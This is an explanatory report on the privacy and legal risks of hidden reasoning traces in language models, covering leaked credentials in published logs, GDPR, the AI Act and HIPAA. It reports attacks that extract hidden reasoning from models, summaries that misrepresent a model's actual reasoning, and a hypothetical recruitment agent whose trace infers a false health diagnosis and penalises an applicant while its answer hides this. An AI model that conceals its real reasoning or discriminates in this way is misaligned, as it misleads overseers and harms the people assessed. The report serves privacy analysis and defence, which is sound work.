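Developers publish logs of agent sessions online, for example so that others can reproduce their work, and many of these logs still contain the model's encrypted reasoning. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks that developers had unknowingly published in session logs. They found 367 items of personally identifiable information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

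That is about 11.6 items of PII and 5.8 credentials per 10,000 blocks. The rate per session is higher because sessions averaged 47 blocks each, and 4.9% of the 6,708 sessions in the logs contained at least one sensitive item. The paper also gives larger totals of 704 distinct items from genuine user sessions and 912 when benchmark runs are included, which would be 29 items per 10,000 blocks. These figures give only a rough indication of scale.

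These figures can't be compared with the much higher ones from the booking test, in which most models put profile data in about half of their traces or more. Every booking prompt contained a full personal profile, whereas many steps in a coding session involve no private data. Sessions full of obvious secrets were also probably less likely to appear in the logs, because the owners had chosen to publish them and some had removed sensitive text first.

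The studies also define a leak differently. Unlike the booking test, the study by Panfilov and colleagues had no privacy instruction or known profile to check the traces against. It used a language model to flag anything that looked like a privacy violation, even if the agent had a good reason to mention it. Much of the personal information in the total of 912 came from logs of benchmark runs with invented people.

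The study shows how private data gets into hidden traces. One recurring cause was a request to remove that data. When a user asked an agent to anonymise a session or remove keys from a project before publishing it, the model repeated the values it had to remove in its trace. The user could then publish a clean project along with an encrypted block that contained the keys.

Of the 704 items from genuine user sessions, 640 (91%) also appeared in the visible conversation, so the trace repeated something the log already exposed. The other 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The researchers suggest that users had deleted them from the visible text before sharing the log, or that the model had produced them from memory.

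Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data than published ones. *Soei* (2026), a system for recording what coding agents do, provides a small piece of evidence for this. It searched 45 sessions from one developer's work over five months and found strings that looked like credentials in 16 of them. Only 44 of the 1,326 affected records were the developer's own prompts. The rest were messages the agents wrote (654) and instructions they sent to tools (628).

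Many of the matches may have been false alarms, since only 208 were high-confidence, and the count doesn't separate traces from the agents' other messages. But those 208 matches involved just five distinct credentials, which shows how an agent can turn a few secrets into hundreds of copies that someone has to find and delete.

### What the providers changed

The weakness that made the published blocks readable can no longer be exploited. The cryptographer Matthew Green reported the underlying problem in May 2026 and says the providers did not acknowledge any security implications at the time. But according to Panfilov and colleagues, every affected provider acknowledged the report from the larger study, and the providers have since tightened their checks on hidden blocks, for example by tying each block to its own conversation.

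The fix came too late for logs that others had already copied and read, so the researchers advise users to treat any secret in a shared trace as exposed. They also recommend removing the reasoning blocks from a log before publishing it, because users can't edit a block they can't read.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models, with activity dating back to early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators did not gain direct access to stored user conversations, but acknowledges that hidden reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

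OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes the company's wider defences. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is concerned that exact traces help others train models with dangerous skills, such as hacking. The report's headings cover cyber safety, coordinated campaigns and national security, but not users' privacy.

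Users still benefit from these defences, whatever the provider's motive. For example, a patient is better off if outsiders can't extract a trace that contains their diagnosis. Protecting trade secrets and protecting privacy are therefore both reasons to hide traces, but privacy is a much stronger reason to delete them. Once outsiders can't read a trace, deleting it does little more to protect trade secrets, because the provider already knows how its own model reasons. But it would also protect the patient's diagnosis from the provider's staff and from anyone who later breaks into its servers.

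Hiding traces creates a privacy problem too, because customers can't check or correct what a trace contains. O’Shei also objects on practical grounds, arguing that operators need to see the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

Providers could delete each trace as soon as the model has answered. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this approach and that recent Qwen models have a setting for it. The model then starts the next turn without its earlier reasoning, and a monitor can't go back to the trace if something goes wrong later. An operator would also have to make sure that its own logs didn't keep the text.

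### Secrets planted in prompts

Customers can't easily check the promises in a provider's terms. Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, tested some of them with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their creator when someone uses them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos planted these tokens in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and zero-data-retention settings that companies had ignored.

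KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes a team that sent access keys for Amazon's cloud service, passwords, host names and web addresses as bait to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if anyone used it, the team would know which route had leaked it.

McDaniel (2026) explains in *Dragos Canary Study* that a request often passes through a router, a company that forwards it to one of several firms offering the model, sometimes whichever is cheapest. Every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response. The team traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them ran through a system that nobody could identify. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts and so benefits from alarm about the results.

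Attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The attackers began using some of the stolen keys within hours. Separately, one AI lab opened secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention. McDaniel concludes that the setting binds only the first company that receives a request.

OpenRouter, a large router service, responded on November 22. It removed three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) as eligible for zero data retention. It said its own systems had not been compromised.

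The study measured what happens to prompts and gives no leak rate for traces. This kind of test can't show whether a thief copied a key from the prompt or from a trace that repeated it, because the stolen key works equally well either way. The results are still relevant to traces when a company hosts an open-weight model and returns the raw trace in the response, because every company on the route can then read the trace too.

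This adds little risk for a password that is already in the prompt, but it matters more for conclusions that exist only in the trace, such as a probable diagnosis that the model inferred from a list of medicines. To study this, researchers could adapt the Dragos method by giving a model two halves of a fake web address and having it join them only in its reasoning. A visit to the full address would then suggest that someone had read the trace.

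### What outsiders can't observe

No outside study shows how often the hidden traces that providers hold contain private data. The published logs came only from developers who chose to share their work, so they probably underrepresent medical, legal and personal conversations. Researchers also can't reliably measure this from the summaries that providers supply. Panfilov and colleagues found that the hidden text was roughly five times as long as the summary, and that a considerable number of summaries misrepresented the reasoning. A trace could therefore contain a diagnosis that the summary omits.

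Outsiders also can't see who reads the traces. OpenAI documents when staff are allowed to review content, but not how many traces they open, how often a software alert prompts them to, or whether they see the full trace or only the flagged part.

Providers could estimate how often stored traces contain private data by running a detector on a random sample, and publish the rate. They could also publish the number of traces that staff had opened. The sample would leave out customers with zero data retention, since the provider should have no stored traces from them. Those customers include organisations that handle health data and financial records, so the published rate could be too low.

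## Data protection law applied to reasoning traces

Providers disclose little about the traces they hold, so anyone who wants to see or delete a trace about themselves depends on the law. In the EU, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The UK kept a similar version after leaving the EU. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes the GDPR as presuming that any use of personal data is illegal unless it has a sound basis.

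More of data protection law applies to a job application than to a restaurant booking. Suppose Ines Bakker applies for a payroll job, and the employer scores her with a recruitment assistant that runs on a rented model. The trace reads: "Ines Bakker has six years in payroll, and the post requires five. She was out of work for 14 months and volunteers with a bipolar support group, so she probably has bipolar disorder. The gap counts against her." The final answer gives her 61 out of 100 and mentions only a career gap. The guess about her health is a hidden leak, and it is wrong. She had taken the time off to care for her brother.

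### Whether a trace is personal data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The trace names Bakker, so she is easy to identify. It is less clear whether the model's reasoning *relates to* her or only to the employer's way of choosing staff. The Court of Justice of the EU, the final authority on EU law, has ruled twice on reasoning that people wrote about other people but has not ruled on reasoning traces, so those judgments apply to traces only by analogy.

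In YS and Others (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see an internal document in which a case officer had explained a draft decision. The EU Court of Justice held that the facts about each applicant were personal data, even where the legal analysis repeated them, but that the analysis was not, because it showed how the authority had applied the law. Applicants also couldn't check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a date of birth.

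Nowak (C-434/16, 2017) supports the opposite conclusion. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The definition covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The comments met this test because they assessed his performance and could affect his career.

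Applied to Bakker's trace, the two judgments give these results:

| Part of the trace | Closest precedent | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| She has six years in payroll | The facts in YS | Personal data |
| The post requires five | The legal rules in YS | Not personal data on its own |
| She probably has bipolar disorder | The examiner's comments in Nowak | Personal data |
| The gap counts against her | Nowak, although an employer could cite YS | Probably personal data |

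Nowak fits the last row better, because the model is assessing a candidate, as the examiner was. The employer's best argument is that the sentence only applies a hiring rule to facts that Bakker can already check. That argument fails for the guess about her health, which she could easily show to be false. A trace about a named person will therefore almost always contain some personal data, but it is uncertain how much of the surrounding reasoning also counts as personal data.

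A third case, EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P), concerns opinions and disguised identities. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the commenters' names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters about Deloitte. The court applied the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

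According to the press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), personal opinions are necessarily closely linked to the person who holds them. If Bakker's cover letter complains that employers undervalue carers and the trace repeats the complaint, that part of the trace is her personal data. This reasoning doesn't extend to the model's own opinions, because a model is not a person. The test from Nowak determines whether those opinions relate to Bakker.

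The Court also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the employer replaced Bakker's name with "Candidate 17" before sending her application, the trace might not be personal data for the model's provider. It would still be personal data for the employer, which can match the number to her name. Removing her name may not be enough, though, because exact employment dates and an unusual volunteer role could still identify her to the provider. Either way, the employer would have to tell her who receives her data, because the Court judges that duty from the controller's point of view at the time of collection, before any names are removed.

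The definition could still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this recipient-by-recipient approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The national governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

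### Controllers, processors and the two regulators' reports

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. Two regulators have considered how these roles and duties apply to AI agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published a guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report in January 2026 that sets out its early thinking and is explicitly not formal guidance.

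The AEPD often refers to a "chain of thoughts", but it uses the term more broadly than AI researchers do. It means all the steps an agent takes to complete a task, including tool calls and transfers between systems. The written trace is one part of that sequence, so the AEPD's advice on intermediate data covers traces, though it did not write that advice specifically for them.

The AEPD suggests assigning the roles by asking who would be controller and who would be processor if people did the same work. In its example, an agent that arranges business trips has the same role as a travel agency hired by the employer. By that method, Bakker's employer is the controller, and the model's provider is a processor, like a recruitment firm that screens applicants on the employer's instructions.

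The comparison works for the roles but is less reliable for the amount of data. A recruiter can silently wonder whether Bakker has been ill, but a model that reasons in writing creates a record of the same question, so replacing the recruiter can produce health data that the old process did not. The AEPD allows for this by telling controllers to consider any additional processing by the digital components.

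A provider can change from processor to controller if it uses the trace for its own purposes, because Article 28 of the GDPR treats a processor that decides the purposes of processing as the controller for that processing. The AEPD gives retraining models and security as examples of such uses. It accepts that they may be lawful, but expects the employer to check them. A provider that trains on Bakker's trace would clearly become a controller. A provider that scans the trace for breaches of its own usage rules probably would too, although it could argue that the scanning is part of keeping the service secure for the employer.

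When a person uses a chatbot directly rather than through an employer, the provider is usually the controller. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a host who asks an assistant to organise a dinner doesn't become responsible for a pregnant guest's data, but the exemption doesn't cover the provider.

### Purpose, necessity and storage

A controller must collect data for specific purposes and must not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Scoring an application is a specific purpose, but using the trace for "improving our services" is a different one, which Bakker had no reason to expect when she applied. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes too broadly to accommodate agents with open-ended tasks. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog that summarises the report's chapter on risks, the ICO recommends defining the purpose of each stage of processing separately.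 For a trace, that would mean separate purposes for generating it, sending it back with the next request, and keeping it in a log.

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The AEPD applies this test both to the whole task and to each operation within it. In its example of an agent that answers email, the agent needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check its grammar. In another example, an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list.

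By the same reasoning, Bakker's work history is necessary for scoring her, but the name of the support group probably isn't. The employer could remove the name before giving the application to the model. If the employer leaves it in, each repetition in the trace records it again, and the employer should be able to justify each recording.

The employer could reply that nobody knows in advance which facts a model will need, and that a model may reason worse if it can't mention them. Courts generally don't read "necessary" as "indispensable", so the argument has some force. It is weaker where the model could reason just as well with a placeholder instead of the private detail. The legal answer therefore depends partly on experiments that compare how well models perform with and without private details in the trace.

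Data does not count as necessary merely because it may prove useful later. Wiggin, a law firm, quotes the ICO's concern about systems that retain information "just because it might be useful in the future". Safety monitoring is a more specific purpose and may justify keeping some traces.

Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), allows controllers to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period. If the trace's only purpose is to produce a score, that purpose ends once the score is produced. The employer might have grounds to keep the trace longer in case Bakker challenges the decision, but it would need to set a period and be able to justify it.

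The AEPD's advice on logs can look contradictory. It recommends keeping records of "the information processed by all reasoning processes" so that processing can be traced, and suggests recording the intermediate data passed between steps so that decisions can be repeated. But it also warns that logs are a "shadow memory" that can turn into excessive surveillance of users, and recommends a "no log" or zero-data-retention policy for components such as the language model.

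These recommendations are compatible if the records are kept in different places. A model that serves several parts of a company processes personal data from all of them, so its log could combine Bakker's application, a colleague's sick note and a customer's complaint. Under the AEPD's recommendation, the model's log would record only where requests came from and what type they were. The controller would keep the content in a separate log for each task, each with its own rules.

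An employer that hosts an open-weight model itself can follow this advice, but one that uses a large American provider can't follow it fully because the provider withholds the raw trace. Anyone who needs that trace must rely on the provider to keep it, which the AEPD wants to avoid.

### Inferred health data and wrong guesses

Article 9 prohibits the processing of special categories of data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Bakker never told the employer anything about her own health, but the model inferred health data about her. In a Lithuanian case in 2022 (C-184/20), the Court held that Article 9 also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, as a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information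 is correct. The guess about bipolar disorder is therefore very likely special-category data, even though Bakker doesn't have the condition.

Both regulators recognise this risk. The AEPD lists breaches of Article 9 and inferences about "new categories of data" among the dangers of an uncontrolled reasoning process. The ICO mentions the unintended use or inference of special-category data. Neither suggests that unrequested inferences are exempt.

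An exception that would cover the guess is hard to find. Explicit consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may feel unable to refuse. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO sees a similar difficulty unless people can use a system without giving up such data. Where no exception is available, the ICO recommends technical measures that restrict the system's ability to infer or use such data. An instruction in the prompt is unlikely to be enough, because the models in the booking and records tests often put private data in their traces after being told not to. A hospital would have an easier case. Article 9 allows processing for medical care under a duty of professional secrecy, so a hospital's assistant can reason about a patient's diagnosis when diagnosis is its task.

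Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The trace accurately records what the model wrote but describes Bakker inaccurately. In Nowak, the Court held that a candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers afterwards, because the errors show what the candidate knew. It added that examiners' comments could be inaccurate if they failed to record the examiner's assessment properly. Taken alone, that reasoning would protect the trace from correction, because the trace faithfully records a bad assessment.

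The AEPD takes a stricter view and counts the "inference of erroneous personal data" as a failure of accuracy. That approach is better for the guess about Bakker's health because, unlike an essay mark, the guess is a factual claim that someone can check. Accuracy matters most if someone reuses the trace. The AEPD describes how an agent can receive incomplete data about a person, treat it as complete, and then take further wrong steps. Data Protection Report (2026), another legal blog, notes the ICO's concern that such errors could "cascade" across tools, databases and other agents. If the trace stays in the context and the employer next asks which applicants could handle a stressful post, the false diagnosis may also influence that answer.

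Longer reasoning doesn't remove this duty. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning can improve accuracy but warns that the text still comes from statistical patterns and may contain invented facts.

### Designing the system to expose less

Under Article 25, controllers must build data protection into a system from the start, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risk to people. The AEPD's guide applies this to reasoning by stating that an agent should minimise, isolate and protect personal data at every step, which it lists as perception, memory, reasoning and action. A filter that checks only the final answer would not protect personal data during perception, memory or reasoning.

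For the recruitment assistant, the AEPD's suggestions would mean removing irrelevant details from applications and placing a small model between steps to detect unnecessary sensitive data. The employer could also keep each recruitment round's memory separate. For tasks with a known structure, the AEPD suggests that the organisation fix the main steps and let the model fill in the details. An employer could, for instance, have the model compare each requirement with the relevant line of the work history, which would give it less opportunity to speculate about gaps.

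The AEPD also warns against accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre". This applies to confidentiality instructions. Telling the model to keep health data out of its trace documents an employer's intention, but the employer should also test a sample of traces, if it can read them, to check that the instruction works. With a closed model, it would have to ask the provider for test results or choose a model whose traces it can inspect. The cost of that choice counts under Article 25, so the law does not require every small employer to run its own model.

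### Access to a hidden trace

Article 15 entitles Bakker to a copy of her personal data and does not exempt text that the organisation never meant to show anyone. The case officer's document in YS was also internal, and the applicants could still obtain the facts it contained. If a trace about Bakker exists when she asks, her right of access in principle covers the personal data in it.

In YS, the Court allowed the authority to provide a full summary of the data instead of the document. In a later Austrian case (C-487/21, 2023), it held that the GDPR entitles people to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of their data, including extracts from documents when they need those extracts to understand the data. The summaries providers generate for developers are unlikely to meet this standard. A summary that reads "assessed the candidate's experience and a career gap" leaves out the diagnosis,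 the part Bakker most needs to see.

Her request goes to the employer, which may have no readable copy. The employer, as controller, would have to ask the provider, which as processor must help it answer such requests. The employer normally has a month to reply, and the provider may delete the trace within that time under its routine retention schedule. If the employer's logs hold an encrypted copy that only the provider can decrypt, the copy is probably still personal data for the employer, because the employer can ask the provider to decrypt it. No court has tested that argument for an encrypted trace.

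The provider might refuse on the ground that traces reveal trade secrets, but Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) limits that defence. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the credit agency claimed that this was a trade secret. The Court held that a trade secret doesn't automatically defeat such a request. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The provider therefore can't refuse Bakker's request just by citing a general policy of never releasing raw traces. The authority could order it to release the sentences about her without the rest of the trace.

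People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. In the same judgment, the Court read this as an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation *actually applied*. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The organisation could, for example, tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

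Handing over a long raw trace would therefore be a poor way to explain Bakker's score, because the trace might be unreadable and might also be unfaithful. If the gap lowered her score by 20 points and the trace mentions it only in passing, the trace doesn't describe the logic that was applied. The employer could get better evidence by running her application again without the gap and comparing the scores. It would still have to search the trace for her personal data to answer her access request, because the right of access covers that data whether or not the trace explains the score.

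The right to an explanation is also narrower than the right of access, because it mainly applies to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An employer's defence that a recruiter made the final choice is weak if the recruiter almost always follows the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily.

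### Correction and deletion

Bakker can ask the employer to correct the false diagnosis. Changing the trace would make it a false record of the model's output, and some providers' servers reject altered reasoning. The employer could attach a correction to the record, but deletion is usually simpler, since the employer had no good reason to hold the model's guess.

Article 17 gives her a right to deletion when the data is no longer necessary or the processing was unlawful. The employer must then look beyond the application file, because copies of the diagnosis may exist in the provider's logs, the encrypted record, a stored summary and the context of a later conversation. Even after the employer deletes the diagnosis from its own database, a model can reveal details from an old trace, as a few did in the hospital records test.

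The AEPD says that an agent's memory and logs must both allow people to exercise their rights, and that organisations must design for this in advance. It notes that logs may hold data about people who should never have been part of the task. In Bakker's trace, that could include her brother. The AEPD adds that employees' prompts can trigger many operations on personal data, and that a justified access request could cover the prompts themselves. The ICO lists difficulty in exercising rights as a new risk, because one person's data may be hard to find across several connected systems.

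A search for "Bakker" would miss a trace that refers to her only as "the candidate" or "Candidate 17". A practical design would label each trace with a case number when the software creates it, so that the employer could find and delete all copies together. The label is also personal data, but it lets the employer delete the rest on time.

The right to deletion does not cover data that an organisation needs to comply with another legal duty or to defend a legal claim. An employer could therefore refuse to delete traces if another law required it to keep them, and the EU's AI Act is the law most likely to require this.

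### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems that evaluate job applicants but not ordinary restaurant booking assistants. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops the high-risk system. Here that is the vendor of the recruitment assistant, which may not have made the model. The employer is the "deployer".

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
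|---|---|---|
| 12 | The vendor | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The vendor | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | The employer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

The six-month minimum gives way where other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the Act mentions data protection law in particular.

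None of these articles mentions reasoning traces. Article 12 requires the recording of "events" that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation, but the Act doesn't define an event. An official could argue that traces should be included because a log entry such as "scored Bakker 61" reveals little about risk, whereas a trace containing "she probably has bipolar disorder" reveals unlawful discrimination. This argument is serious, especially for systems whose failures are visible only in their reasoning.

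The Act's wording supports a narrower reading. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The list doesn't include internal reasoning, even though these systems are among the most sensitive that the Act covers. A log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and human decisions would therefore probably satisfy the Act for the recruitment assistant. The vendor may also log the trace, but would need a separate justification under the GDPR for doing so.

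On this reading, the employer's logging duty wouldn't justify refusing to delete the false diagnosis. The employer could delete the trace and still keep a record that the system produced a score on a certain date.

The duties in Articles 19 and 26 are also limited to logs that the vendor or employer controls, and the maker of a closed model controls the raw trace. If regulators decided that traces count as events, the vendor would have to negotiate access to them. The Act already requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply.

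These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It is also called a Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry.

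The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26. A new provision does, however, let the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, for systems in regulated products where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify the details, so a maker of medical devices can't yet be sure which logging rules will apply to it.

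The amended Act leaves the GDPR in force, with limited exceptions. One allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. A vendor could perhaps rely on this exception to test whether guesses about applicants' health lower their scores. The Act has no similar exception for routine logs, so it does not permit anyone to store Bakker's supposed diagnosis just because it appeared in a trace.

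### A comparison with California

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe separate laws for particular sectors, with general consumer protection covering much of the rest. Several states have since passed broader laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to businesses whose revenue or data use exceeds certain thresholds, and covers job applicants as well as customers.

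California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics or behaviour. If Bakker had applied to a large Californian employer, she could have argued that the guess about her health was such an inference. The employer might reply that one passing remark in a trace isn't a profile, but that would be hard to defend if the remark contributed to her score. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can request inferences that a business generated internally. The business can protect the trade secrets behind its method, but it must still disclose the inference. This is close to the position in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the attorney general's opinion doesn't bind the courts.

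The two laws differ more on whether the employer may create the inference. The GDPR forbids processing health data unless an exception applies. California generally allows it, but requires the use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate and gives people a right to limit some uses of sensitive information. California's right to deletion is also narrower, because it covers only information the business collected from the person. Bakker could have her application deleted, but the employer could argue that the diagnosis came from the model rather than from her, in which case she might have a right to read it but not to have it erased.

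## Professional secrecy, contracts and court orders

A company whose takeover plan appears in a trace can't rely on data protection law, but duties of confidence from professional rules, statutes and contracts may protect the plan. Most of the examples here are American because US courts have issued the main rulings on AI conversations.

### A lawyer's duty to a client

Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers from revealing information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, unless an exception applies. The rule covers almost everything a lawyer learns from the work, whatever the source, and lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to it.

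The association applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which may reuse what lawyers type into them. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering the client's information into such a tool, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also warns that a self-learning tool can expose one client's information to lawyers at the same firm who represent other clients.

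Opinion 512 came out six weeks before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In later guidance, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, accepts that lawyers may be unable to disable some AI features. It encourages them to rely on business-grade safeguards where they can't offer clients an opt-out. Hidden traces are one such feature. A lawyer can choose the provider and negotiate how long it keeps traces, but can't inspect or edit the ones it withholds.

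Since the provider already has the prompt, the main extra risk from a trace comes from what the model adds. Suppose a lawyer uploads 200 emails and asks for a timeline, and the model writes in its trace that the client's account of a meeting contradicts two of the emails, so he is probably lying. The other side would want to see that conclusion, which a careful lawyer might have chosen not to write down.

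### One agent, two clients

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to work for two clients, Alder and Brook. Alder is a food company that secretly plans to buy a dairy called Corran, and Brook is a farm that sells milk to Corran. A lawyer asks the agent to draft Brook's new supply contract. The agent's trace reads: "Alder's file says it will buy Corran in March. I must not tell Brook." The draft is a standard contract that doesn't mention Alder.

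Rule 1.6 forbids *revealing* information, so whether the firm has breached its duty to Alder depends largely on who can read or reuse the trace:

| Who can read or reuse the trace | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Nobody, because the software deletes it at once | Nobody has learned the secret, so probably no breach |
| A lawyer who already acts for both clients | No new disclosure |
| Another lawyer at the firm | Usually allowed, unless Alder restricted the file to named lawyers or the firm has separated the two teams |
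| The AI provider's staff | Depends on the provider's contract and on what Alder agreed to |
| Brook | A breach |
| The agent, later in Brook's case | No disclosure yet, but a later answer could reveal the plan |

Even in the first row's case, the firm should ask why an agent working for Brook could open Alder's file. The duty to make reasonable efforts applies before anything leaks, and a firm that gives one agent every client's files may already have breached that duty.

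Reading the trace may leave a lawyer worse off even if she is allowed to read it. If the lawyer handling Brook's contract learns of the takeover, she knows something that matters to Brook but can't tell Brook. The firm may then have to stop acting for one of the two clients.

The agent may also have used the secret without revealing it in its answer. Rule 1.8(b) bars a lawyer from *using* a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent. If the agent had added a clause letting Brook end the contract when Corran changes owner, the draft still wouldn't mention Alder, but the clause could make Corran less valuable to Alder. Such clauses are common, so the draft alone wouldn't show why the agent included one. The trace might help, if it is faithful. The firm could also run the request several times with access to Alder's file and several times without it, then compare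 the drafts.

The most reliable protection is to give the agent a separate workspace for each client, so that Alder's file never enters the context. Instructing the agent to keep the clients' secrets apart is much less reliable, since models in the hospital records test often restated protected records in their traces.

### Health information under HIPAA

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them, known as business associates. A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with an AI company before sending it patient records. HIPAA generally does not protect people who describe their symptoms to a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's maker is not acting for a hospital or an insurer.

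HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the patient information they need for a given purpose. The standard doesn't apply to disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, so a family doctor can send a specialist a patient's full history. It does apply to billing, so if an AI billing agent needs only a procedure code and an insurance number, a hospital that gives it the whole record has probably broken the standard, even if the rest of the record never appears in the model's reasoning trace.

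Traces can also expose patient information to engineers, who may open an agent's logs to fix it and treat them as technical files even though they contain diagnoses. HIPAA requires a hospital to limit each employee's access to what the job needs, so the hospital has to control access to those logs as it does for patient records. A company that stores the hospital's traces probably needs a business associate agreement even if the traces are encrypted and it has no key, because the US health department's guidance on cloud services treats companies that store encrypted patient data this way as business associates.

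Under HIPAA, whether a hospital must report a breach also depends partly on who read the information. A hospital that uses or discloses information improperly must notify the patient unless an exception applies or it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor in that probability is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. A hospital might therefore not have to report that an agent restated the wrong patient's diagnosis in an unread trace, but it would need access records to show that nobody had opened the trace. If the trace had appeared on another patient's screen, the hospital would very likely have to report the breach.

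### Trade secrets and confidential instructions

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU law has a similar test. Owners can share a secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing protection, so sending it to an AI provider on strict business terms can be reasonable. Pasting it into a consumer account whose terms allow training is much harder to defend as a reasonable measure.

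A secret can be easier to find in a trace than in the prompt. Suppose a manufacturer uploads 400 pages of test results and asks a model for a maintenance schedule. In its trace, the model writes that the company's new coating holds only if workers apply it above 340 degrees. A competitor might need days to find that in the test results but could read it in the trace in seconds. Disclosure can also do permanent damage, because trade secret protection ends once the information becomes generally known.

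Reasoning traces also complicate confidentiality agreements, which often limit who may receive a partner's information and require the recipient to return or destroy it when the project ends. A company that deletes the partner's files but keeps its agent's logs may still hold that information. Some providers return reasoning in encrypted form, and if the logs contain it, the company can't check it for the partner's information. The safest course is to delete those records along with the files.

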